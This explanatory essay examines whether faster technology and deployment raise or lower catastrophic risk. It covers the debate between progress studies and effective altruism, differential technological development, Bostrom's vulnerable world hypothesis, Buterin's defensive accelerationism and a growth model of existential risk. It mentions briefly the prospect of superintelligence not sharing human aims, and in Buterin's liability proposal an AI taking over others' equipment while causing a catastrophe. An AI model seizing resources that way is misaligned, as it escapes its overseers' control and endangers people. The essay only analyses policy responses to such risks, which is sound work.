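# Does faster deployment of advanced technology raise or lower catastrophic risk, and does regulation help?

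## Who disagrees about speed and safety, and the terms they use

Economists, philosophers and technologists disagree about whether faster technological progress makes a global catastrophe more or less likely. Growth advocates hold that it makes the world safer, because richer and better-equipped societies get through dangerous periods sooner and can pay for protection. Safety-focused researchers hold that new technologies can bring dangers before anyone knows how to handle them, and that humanity could not recover from some mistakes. Growth advocates often see regulation as slowing the progress that would protect people, while many safety researchers see it as a way to gain time. People have had versions of this argument about nuclear power and biotechnology, but most current versions concern artificial intelligence.

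In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan calls for the United States and China to agree to temporarily pause work on frontier models (AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) and to delay until 2040 the arrival of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task). Delay "gives society more time to prepare", Kokotajlo said in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026). "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, adding that anyone who wants the abundance has to avoid the risks on the way to it.

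James Pethokoukis, a pro-growth writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote a scathing reply in *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026). He accepts that superintelligence may come soon but finds the plan's economics absurd, with output growing by 50 percent in 2032 and by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037 while employment falls to 12 percent. He argues that the public would never accept this. Both men expect powerful AI and want growth, but they disagree about whether a negotiated delay is a sensible way to get it.

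### Humanity in a car

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, described the disagreement in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021). "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. "XR" is existential risk. Progress studies is Crawford's own movement, which asks what causes progress and how to get more of it. Crawford compares humanity to people in a car on a highway. Both movements think the trip is good and that, short of a crash, faster is better. The existential-risk camp thinks the car is out of control, so nobody should accelerate until the steering improves, and perhaps the driver should slow down. The progress camp thinks the car is already losing speed, so it wants to focus on the accelerator and treats better steering as needed but secondary.

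Crawford then asked how much the other side would give up for safety. He argued that if faster progress could end poverty a century earlier, failing to speed up would itself be close to a global catastrophe. The answers were milder than he expected. One commenter thought most longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) would not want to stop progress in general, though they might want to slow particular fields such as advanced AI. Another said that energy, agriculture and most of medicine were not in dispute because they have little effect on existential risk.

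A third commenter said progress advocates treat the drive as a holiday, where time is short and delay wastes it. The commenter compared it instead to a one-way move to a place where one's descendants will live forever. In that case, arriving at all matters far more than arriving early, and by the commenter's rough figure a delay of ten million years would lose only about 1 percent of what the future could hold. The commenter also listed several ways a growth advocate could resist this argument. Existential risk may be much lower than a few percent, efforts to reduce it may achieve almost nothing, or a temporary stagnation may become permanent. The risk may also be so high that nobody can fix it, which would leave only the next few centuries to improve, a view the commenter associated with the economist Tyler Cowen. Most of these are factual claims, which makes the dispute easier to resolve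 than a clash of temperaments would be.

Three years later Crawford returned to the subject with Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024). He attributed the disagreement partly to temperament and partly to a difference in belief. Effective altruists tend to see progress as nearly unstoppable, so pushing against it with full force looks harmless to them and might delay it by a decade or two. His own side sees progress as fragile because most inventive periods in history were short and died out, and so would find the same push reckless.

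Collier answered that society can also practise differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, for instance vaccines for neglected diseases ahead of tools for making bioweapons. Crawford agreed that this is possible but complained that few of its advocates say which technologies they mean. Without such detail, he said, the idea "slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress". Collier conceded that the overregulation of American nuclear power was a terrible mistake and said she could easily see her own side making a similar one.

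### The case for speed

Growth advocates make four claims about catastrophe. First, if the world's present level of technology carries some risk each year, moving past it sooner means fewer years of exposure. Economists have built growth models around this idea. Second, growth makes societies wealthier, and wealthier societies can spend more on safety. Third, faster science produces defences sooner. Crawford's favourite example is far-UVC, germicidal light that could clear the air of viruses in occupied rooms. Effective altruists also want it, to protect against engineered pandemics. Fourth, rules delay protection. Crawford wants the US nuclear regulator to approve more reactors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make medicines easier to develop.

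Not everyone on this side holds all four. Cowen, in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), argues that sustained growth deserves something close to moral priority because its benefits compound, within limits set by human rights. On AI, he emphasizes rivalry between states. According to the summary of his March 2026 column in The Free Press, governments may be tempted to slow AI development, but "our enemies won't". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is far more absolute. He wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023) and called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder" (reported by 404 Media). He lists "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies. His argument counts the deaths caused by delay but not those that faster development might cause, so it cannot by itself settle which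 course kills fewer people.

Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, whose book *Abundance* (2025) gave a political movement its name, write mainly about subjects other than catastrophic risk. MPR News' *Derek Thompson and Ezra Klein's new book looks at 'failed liberal policies'* (2025) summarises their charge that well-meant progressive policies have made housing and green energy scarce. Klein's remedy, in Talk Easy's *Ezra Klein's Call for 'Abundance' in America* (2025), is to "build and invent more of what we need". This argument against bottlenecks in construction and invention doesn't establish how fast to build a technology that might get out of control.

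### The case for caution

One of the safety side's four answers is that dangers may arrive before defences. In the discussion under Crawford's 2021 post, one commenter wrote that known technology did not yet allow anyone to kill most of the world's population with a bioweapon, and that every year of delay gave universal sequencing and other defences a chance to be ready first. Another answer is that some errors are irreversible. Societies usually learn by trial and error, but they could not learn from an error that caused extinction.

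Competition also erodes caution. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Pethokoukis's own newsletter has an example, in an interview with Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Demis Hassabis. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on condition that a board would oversee safety and ethics, then spent three years in a secret legal fight to make Google's parent company honour the deal. Mallaby told Pethokoukis that if Hassabis shut DeepMind tomorrow, AI would hardly slow, because so many other laboratories are competing.

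The remaining answer is that rules can provide more time. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing the frontier", which means limiting how fast the most capable systems improve. Cowen considers the same competition but concludes that if rivals will not stop, slowing down at home only gives them the lead. The two camps therefore disagree partly about whether rivals would accept and keep an agreement.

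Three writers have done much to shape this side. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development in an early essay. Collier points out that in the same essay Bostrom thought bans could not work and considered that humanity might have to build advanced AI faster, as protection against self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford took this as a warning about how badly people predict the order in which dangers will arise. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the century at about one in six, with one in ten from AI that does not share human aims and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. These are his considered judgements, since no one can derive such figures from a record of past extinctions. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes furthest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue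 that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, and they want a worldwide halt.

### Mixed positions

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing factions rather than two opposing sides, and the abundance movement fits that description. Klein wrote in the *New York Times* in March 2023 that humanity must either adapt faster to AI or decide collectively to slow it. Matthew Yglesias, another prominent abundance writer, takes the danger of extinction seriously and has published *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (2026). Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, attacks calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence and attributes them to an aversion to market disruption. A reviewer of *Abundance* in City Journal worried instead that AI safety rules would keep out new companies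 and favour the large ones that can afford to comply.

Some people want speed for some technologies and restraint for others. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky complained that the medical system, including the FDA, kept a better intravenous formula from critically ill infants. Wanting faster drug approval is consistent with wanting slower frontier AI, because a bad drug harms the patients who take it and doctors can withdraw it, whereas the feared AI failure would reach everyone and the AI could not be withdrawn. Others come to restraint through their interest in growth. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) supports pacing on the ground that smooth progress is fast progress. In the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), the growth economist Chad Jones asks whether society spends far too little on reducing AI's risks.

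The safety side is also divided. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower AI development, though he still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed his diagnosis but objected to the idea that the industry should police itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China.

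People who worry about AI and people who are enthusiastic about it both expect it to transform the economy. Cowen has challenged the worriers to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026) replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that they have mostly advised buying shares such as Nvidia's, because they expect this transformation too. He adds that the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, disagree with both groups in a different way. They expect AI to have effects on the scale of electricity or the internet, but not to become a separate superintelligent species.

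### Terms for risk and speed

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of many millions of deaths or worse, such as a pandemic that kills fifty million people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare.

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, usually a year. If a world war has one chance in a thousand of breaking out in any given year, the hazard rate from that source is 0.1 percent a year. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over the whole future, so 0.1 percent a year for a hundred years, and nothing afterwards, gives a cumulative risk of 0.1. The total is not itself a probability and can exceed 1. To turn it into a chance of survival, one takes

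survival = e^(−cumulative risk),

which is about 90 percent for a total of 0.1. If the same hazard lasts a thousand years, the total is 1 and the chance of survival drops to about 37 percent. A hazard rate that stays above any fixed level forever, however low, makes catastrophe certain in the end.

State risk lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Large nuclear arsenals are an example, since each further year with them brings another chance of accidental war. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing something new (Bostrom calls it "step risk"). Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If that danger had been real, the first test would have caused the disaster whether it took place in 1945 or 1965, and only better understanding could have reduced the risk. Moving faster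 reduces state risk but not transition risk, which it increases if haste leaves too little time for preparation.

Acceleration means reaching the same technologies sooner. Unless someone specifies otherwise, it applies to all of them equally, so that, for example, everything due in 2050 arrives in 2045. Development is the creation of a capability, as when the Chinese startup Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3. Release is making the model available, in this case by putting it online for anyone to download, and diffusion is its spread into the daily work of firms. "Deployment" covers both release and diffusion. The stages can move at very different speeds. Mallaby thinks the frontier is accelerating but companies will need years to reorganise around what already exists. For the same reason, a pause in development would leave plenty of diffusion to come, and Semafor expects today's models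 alone to support years of growth.

### Kinds of regulation

"Regulation" covers rules that act at different moments and cost different amounts of time.

- Disclosure rules make developers report what they know or plan. A Californian law of 2025 makes large AI developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks.
- Standards say how to build or test a product. Crawford admires Underwriters Laboratories, which began devising tests for electrical parts and building materials in the late nineteenth century and so helped to reduce fires.
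- Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, as a carmaker pays for faulty brakes. It deters less when the damage would exceed anything the company owns.
- Pre-release approval forbids release until a regulator or authorised tester has passed the product. The FDA does this with new drugs.
- A moratorium forbids an activity for a time. New York imposed one for a year on very large new data centres in July 2026.

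Other measures are voluntary. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026) describes a presidential order that set up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early government access to them. People who sound opposed to regulation often accept some forms of it. Crawford favours thorough testing of AI models before release and monitoring afterwards, and in his 2021 post he accepted short moratoria to work out safety problems in a particular field. He rejects licences for chips or training runs, and an agency with the power to approve AI systems.

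The first step in judging a proposal is to identify what it would speed up or slow down, and whether it would change the order in which dangers and defences arrive. The next is to add up the risk over the whole course of development, which depends partly on whether richer societies buy more safety. Faster biology, which brings both medical benefits and a danger of engineered pandemics, is a case where this can be tried with numbers. The next questions are how long a dangerous technology is worth waiting for, how much people learn from releasing it early, and how past safety rules affected the risks they addressed. The answers help in assessing a particular rule for advanced AI, or a plan to slow it down.

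## Identify what is being sped up, and in what order technologies arrive

The effect of faster technology on catastrophic risk depends on which technologies speed up. Speeding up everything together shortens the time people are exposed to a danger before a defence against it arrives, while speeding up only the danger lengthens that time. Someone judging a proposal to accelerate "science" or "AI" therefore has to identify the particular technologies it would affect and estimate how much sooner each would arrive.

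### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that in year 10 small groups become able to make a virus far deadlier than any natural one, and that in year 15 a complete defence against it starts working all over the world. In each year between, there is a 1 percent chance that somebody uses the virus to cause a catastrophe. Then

risk = 1 − 0.99^(years between attack and defence),

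and five years of exposure give a risk of about 4.9 percent.

| What changes | Attack arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Everything develops twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Only the attack comes five years sooner | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Only the defence comes five years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 | 0% |

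People could call any of the last three rows "acceleration", but the risk ranges from zero to almost twice the starting figure. Delaying the attack by five years would also remove the risk.

The halving in the second row depends on the annual risk staying at 1 percent and on every part of the defence speeding up. If faster progress also gave twice as many people access to the virus, and so raised the annual risk to 2 percent, the total risk over the shorter gap would still be 4.9 percent. Or suppose the defence takes ten years of research, followed by five years of factory building and international agreement that cannot be sped up. Doubling the speed of research brings the attack to year 5 and the defence to year 10, so the gap is still five years and the risk is unchanged. Growth models in which everything accelerates uniformly, the subject of the next section, leave this problem out.

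An acceleration that looks uniform may also turn out to be uneven. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, imagines a philanthropist who pays to make scientific institutions work better. The grants make people healthier and richer, but they also bring forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer bioweapons. The best defence might come from AI, which companies develop mostly outside the academic system that the philanthropist improved. In that case the danger arrives sooner but the defence does not, as in the third row of the table.

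### Differential technological development

Differential technological development means deliberately changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002) because he doubted that bans on commercially valuable technologies could hold. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. People have some influence over how quickly each technology develops and in what order. In biology, Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

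Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally. This is consistent with the second row of the table, because he was describing the balance of strength at a given time, and getting both technologies sooner can still shorten the wait between them. He wanted advanced AI before nanotechnology because superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology so much that little time would pass between dangerous self-copying machines and the defences against them. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

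Bostrom restated the principle in 2019 with more examples. He said researchers should not work on laser isotope separation, which could make bomb-grade uranium easier to produce, and should think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines. They should instead improve the monitoring of disease outbreaks and the detection of secret weapons programmes. These examples partly answer Crawford's complaint that advocates of the idea rarely say which technologies they mean. Bostrom also pointed out that the principle holds even if humanity eventually builds everything it can, because protection should still come before the threat or, failing that, soon enough afterwards for temporary measures or luck to cover the gap.

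One reply to Crawford in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* argues that speeding up or slowing down the whole economy has little effect on risk for the effort involved, because only a small part of general economic growth goes to the most harmful activities or to preventing disaster. The commenter thought work aimed directly at AI or biological risk would achieve far more.

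### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Reordering technologies helps only if a defence is possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back.

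Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard had found in 1933 that a bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could close the physics departments, but the banned physicists would try to guess why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would find the secret independently. Police could confiscate batteries and glass, but never all of them, and just a few people with a grievance could destroy many cities.

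Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

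A black ball could be an easily made weapon, a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, or a profitable activity that ruins the climate only when billions of people do it.

Bostrom looks for ways to make such a world safe and finds most of them inadequate. Ending all invention is unrealistic, and the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Improving people's motives would help only a little. He thinks halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, since a weapon may be so powerful that very few users are enough to cause a catastrophe. Differential development can buy time, but it cannot solve the problem where attack keeps a lasting advantage. The remaining options are policing good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance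 strong enough to bind states. He illustrates the policing with a tag that everyone must wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose footage AI monitors. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

He does not recommend building this system. It could protect despots from rebellion, and a harmful ideology that captured a world government might be impossible to remove. He concludes that the more likely the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason to develop these powers, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. He also doubts that the world could wait until a black ball is in sight, because international agreements can take decades and the warning might be short.

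The urn also exposes a weakness in differential development, which Bostrom acknowledges. If people know nothing about a ball's colour before drawing it, they can't choose which to draw first. He therefore has to imagine that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour. The strategy's value depends on how well people can read those clues.

### Defensive accelerationism

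Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, shares Bostrom's worry that attack may become too easy but distrusts his remedies. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to Andreessen's manifesto, he agrees that even a decade of delay does enormous harm. But he doesn't think the market alone will choose the right direction, and wants people to choose it deliberately. He calls his position "d/acc", for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. It means speeding up technologies that make protection easier than attack, provided they don't need a powerful central authority to run them.

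He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. Switzerland could give most power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a strong protector who may never give up power.

He favours technologies in four areas. In the physical world, he wants infrastructure and local supplies that don't depend on long supply chains, because he expects the breakdown of those chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Against disease, he wants cleaner indoor air, wastewater monitoring, cheap tests and open-source vaccines that people could make locally and have available less than a month after an outbreak. For computers, he wants secure chips, hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets people prove their citizenship, for instance,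 without revealing who they are. Against misinformation, he admires Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) cites Bostrom's surveillance tag as an example of extreme central control, and objects that the centre is often itself a source of danger. He says that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. But decentralised defences would not deal with every black ball either, since clean air does not protect anyone from a bomb made from glass and a battery. Bostrom and Buterin disagree partly about whether the worst technologies will have adequate defences, and nobody can know that about weapons that don't yet exist.

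The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said that building defences would be a fine plan if strong AI were fifty years away, but that superintelligence might arrive in about six, so the world also has to slow the dangerous work. In 2025 he proposed two specific ways to do that, having offered none in 2023. The first is legal liability, which he would consider extending to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, to give them a strong reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. He regards both as stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. His 2025 position accepts both parts of Bostrom's principle, slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding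 up protective ones.

### Von Neumann's objection

The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* (Fortune, June 1955) that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought that the parts of technology, and the sciences behind them, depend on each other so closely that in the long run only a halt to all progress could hold back a dangerous part. Climate control was one of his examples, since people who learned to improve the weather would also learn to wage war with it.

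He expected any division of science into useful and harmful subjects to dissolve within ten years. He based this estimate on military secrecy, where attempts to keep classified science apart from open science had worked for perhaps half a decade. He added that among rivals, whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage. Only a worldwide authority could enforce a ban, and states able to create such an authority would already have solved their main problem.

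Bostrom's history of nuclear weapons supports von Neumann on knowledge but not on materials. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb four years after the Americans did, and without spies it would have needed only another year or two. Yet more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and partly because fissile material is hard to produce. Harmful uses stayed separate from useful ones where they required something scarce. Scarce materials may give less protection against biological weapons. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which found that makers of biological weapons had struggled mainly with the research, whereas for nuclear terrorism getting the materials was a primary obstacle. AI could supply some of the research skill that these makers lacked.

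Useful and harmful techniques overlap more in some fields than in others. Research into how viruses infect people can help both vaccine designers and weapon makers, but improving an air filter does not teach anyone to build a pathogen. Von Neumann's objection that useful and harmful techniques cannot be separated is therefore strong against plans to slow research that has both uses, and much weaker against plans to speed up defences that share few techniques with attack.

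Clancy replies that a temporary separation may be enough. Von Neumann seemed to think several years were feasible. If AI might soon transform society and provide new defences, those years could be very valuable. Buterin similarly says of his pause in computing power that a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

Von Neumann had partly anticipated this. He granted that a few years' lead can matter in military secrecy, but wrote that a separation of useful from harmful technology would have to last. Which side is right depends on whether a defence arrives. In the worked example, delaying the attack by five years removes the whole risk, because a defence is due in year 15. If no defence ever arrived, the 1 percent annual risk would continue indefinitely, and the chance of catastrophe by year 110 would be 63.4 percent without the delay and 61.5 percent with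 it. Anyone who proposes a short delay should therefore say which defence they expect to have by the end of it.

Von Neumann, as quoted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, recommended relying on year-to-year measures and a long series of small, correct decisions. This is compatible with a good deal of differential development, as long as nobody expects differential development to solve the problem permanently.

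### Attempts to speed up defences

The clearest successes concern the environment. Buterin observes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but only if people work at it. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which has been recovering for decades. Solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. In both cases the harm built up slowly enough for people to measure it and respond, but an engineered pandemic might spread too fast for that.

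Buterin helped start Balvi, a biodefence fund, with the proceeds of a 2021 windfall in Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency. The fund has paid for research on far-UVC light, air-quality testing, cheap molecular tests, vaccines and EPIWATCH, a system that searches public data for early signs of epidemics. Balvi requires everything it funds to be open source. By January 2025, Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition that healthy indoor air matters. These signs of activity are encouraging, but they don't show how much sooner a defence would be ready or how many infections it would prevent.

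Computer security is a harder test, because anyone who can break into people's cryptocurrency wallets can anonymously steal from a pool worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2023 Buterin wrote that people had lost far more to theft and accidents than he would like, but that most of the money had stayed where it was for over a decade. A later section examines another way to favour defenders, which is to give them new AI models before everyone else.

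Some newer programmes try to create more defensive projects. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, used its interview with Buterin to publicise one of them, "def/acc at EF", which the start-up investor Entrepreneur First runs. But many defences will never make good businesses because, like clean air, they protect people who didn't pay for them as well as those who did. Buterin's 2025 essay describes a method called deep funding for distributing donations to such projects. Human jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend those judgements to all the other projects. The method may help donors choose well, but it doesn't raise the money.

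### Typical errors

A common mistake is to cite the benefits of one technology in defence of speeding up another. Buterin shows a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the gains from better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure are much larger than the drops caused by even the world wars. That is good evidence against slowing technology in general, but it is no reason to hurry a method for making viruses more contagious. Someone who defends such a method by pointing to vaccines needs to show that the vaccines would come later without it. Sometimes they would, and Buterin warns that slowing even one sector is risky because sectors are so interconnected. Cautious people make the same mistake in reverse when they cite bioweapons as a reason to slow all of biology.

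Another mistake is to compare a proposal with a standstill and assume that the standstill carries no risk. If all progress stopped tomorrow, the nuclear arsenals would remain, natural pandemics would continue and work on new defences would end. Not everyone would stop, either. Buterin thinks restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear proliferation, but that whoever finds a deniable way to cheat eventually gets ahead. In the worked example, a cautious official might reject doubling all speeds because it leaves a 2.5 percent risk, even though the risk without the doubling is 4.9 percent. Advocates of speed can make the opposite mistake by comparing rapid progress with permanent stagnation, when the actual proposal would delay a single technology by three years. The right comparison is between the dates when the same attack and defence would arrive with the proposal and without it,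 allowing in both cases for what rivals are likely to do.

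## Add up the risk over the whole path, not year by year

A technology can raise the yearly chance of catastrophe and still make it less likely that a catastrophe ever happens. The worked example in the last section covered a single danger, up to the arrival of a defence against it. Over a longer period, societies pass through many levels of technology, and their chance of survival depends on how dangerous each level is and how many years they spend at it.

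Suppose, again with invented numbers, that today's level of technology lasts fifty years and carries a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year. A more dangerous level then lasts another fifty years at 0.4 percent a year, and after that the world is safe.

| Course | Years at 0.1% | Years at 0.4% | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 50 | 50 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Twice as fast throughout | 25 | 25 | 0.125 | 88% |
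| Twice as fast through the milder level only | 25 | 50 | 0.225 | 80% |
| Permanent stop at the milder level | No end | 0 | No limit | 0% |

Both faster courses improve the odds of long-run survival, although they would look like mistakes to someone who considered only year 30, when the hazard rate would be 0.4 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Even in the third row, people reach the dangerous level earlier but spend no longer there, and they avoid 25 years of the milder danger.

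Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, built this reasoning into a formal model that growth advocates have taken up. Aschenbrenner alone wrote the first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) and a revision (2020). The fullest account of the joint model is Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), which has the same title. In December 2025 they published another version with a more careful claim about speed.

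### Faster passage and permanent standstill

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with pure state risk, where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If technology keeps rising, it passes through each level exactly once, so one can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) × (1 / speed at A) dA.

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and speed is how fast A is rising, so 1/speed is the time spent on each unit of technology. Moving faster through any stretch reduces that time and changes nothing else, so the total risk falls. This holds even where the hazard rate is rising, so an acceleration can look reckless at the time and still lower the total risk.

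A temporary acceleration lowers cumulative risk only if that risk was finite to begin with. If the hazard rate doesn't fall towards zero, or falls too slowly, catastrophe is certain at either speed and a temporary acceleration changes only the date. A permanent acceleration can make cumulative risk finite, so that survival is possible. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent divided by the level of technology, which starts at 1. If technology rises by the same amount each year, the hazard rate falls too slowly and cumulative risk grows without limit. If technology grows by 2 percent a year, cumulative risk is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61 percent.

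A permanent standstill keeps the hazard rate at its current level, which eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The hazard rate might drop a great deal, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century again, and if this happened enough times, one of those dangers would presumably end in catastrophe.

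The argument assumes that there is already some man-made risk at the present level of technology. If natural dangers were the only risk, there would be plenty of time, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural dangers cause fewer than one extinction in 870,000 years. The argument also assumes that the hazard rate stays the same while technology stands still, so it doesn't allow for treaties, institutions and habits improving with time.

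### Why a richer society might restrict more

So far there is no reason to expect the later levels of technology to be safe. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people mostly assert a time of perils without defending it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a defence based on wealth, and they make it hard for themselves by assuming that new technology always adds danger unless policy changes. Their hazard function is

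hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

A now measures what society could consume if it permitted everything, and x is the share of this that it permits, between 0 and 1. Setting x below 1 can mean banning a risky production process or paying for protection such as pandemic detection. The constant δ̄ sets the general scale of the risk. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard rate, while halving x cuts it to a quarter.

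The paper requires β to be larger than α, so a society that gets richer can always reduce its risk by keeping consumption steady and putting all its extra output into safety. Otherwise, only a fall in consumption towards zero could keep people safe, which the paper treats as another way of destroying civilisation.

An imaginary planner chooses x at each moment to maximise people's expected wellbeing. She needn't care much about distant generations, and in the simulation she discounts the future at an ordinary 2 percent a year. Cutting permitted use by 1 percent costs 1 percent of consumption and lowers the hazard rate by about β percent. The cut is worth making when

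β × hazard rate × value of the future > C^(1−γ),

where C is consumption. The right-hand side is what the lost consumption was worth, measured, like the left, per proportional change.

At first people are poor, so lost consumption hurts them a lot. The hazard rate is also low, and the future is worth less than it will be later. The planner therefore permits everything, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Eventually reducing the risk becomes worth the lost consumption, and from then on she keeps tightening the restrictions. The result is the existential risk Kuznets curve, named after a similar theory about pollution. Expecting faster growth can make her stricter even before it arrives, because there is a better future to protect.

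Whether the curve falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The simulation sets γ to 1.5, which makes wellbeing 2 − 2/√C, where C is consumption and C = 1 marks a life no better than death. Wellbeing is 1 when consumption is 4, 1.5 at 16, and 1.75 at 64. Each quadrupling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing never rises above 2. More consumption therefore adds little to the wellbeing of a very rich society, which could lose nearly everything in a catastrophe.

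For any γ above 1, the planner eventually cuts the hazard rate by a steady percentage each year, so cumulative risk is finite. At γ = 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/time, too slowly for cumulative risk to stay finite. Below 1, extra consumption remains so attractive that the hazard rate settles at a constant level. Long-run survival under this planner therefore requires γ above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite studies of work and investment choices that estimate γ to be above 1. Those studies concern people at familiar incomes, so applying them to societies many times richer is an extrapolation.

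Growth also has to be fast enough that people keep becoming more willing to pay for safety. With the simulation's values, catastrophe is certain unless technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. Steady percentage growth always meets this condition, but growth by a fixed amount each year does not.

### A ten-year leap in numbers

The simulation starts in about 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and reaches the present in year 75. It is calibrated so that the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern popularized in 2007. The rate rises for another 25 years or so, to a little under 0.2 percent, and then declines. Added up from today onward, it gives a cumulative risk of 0.43, which corresponds to about a 65 percent chance of survival.

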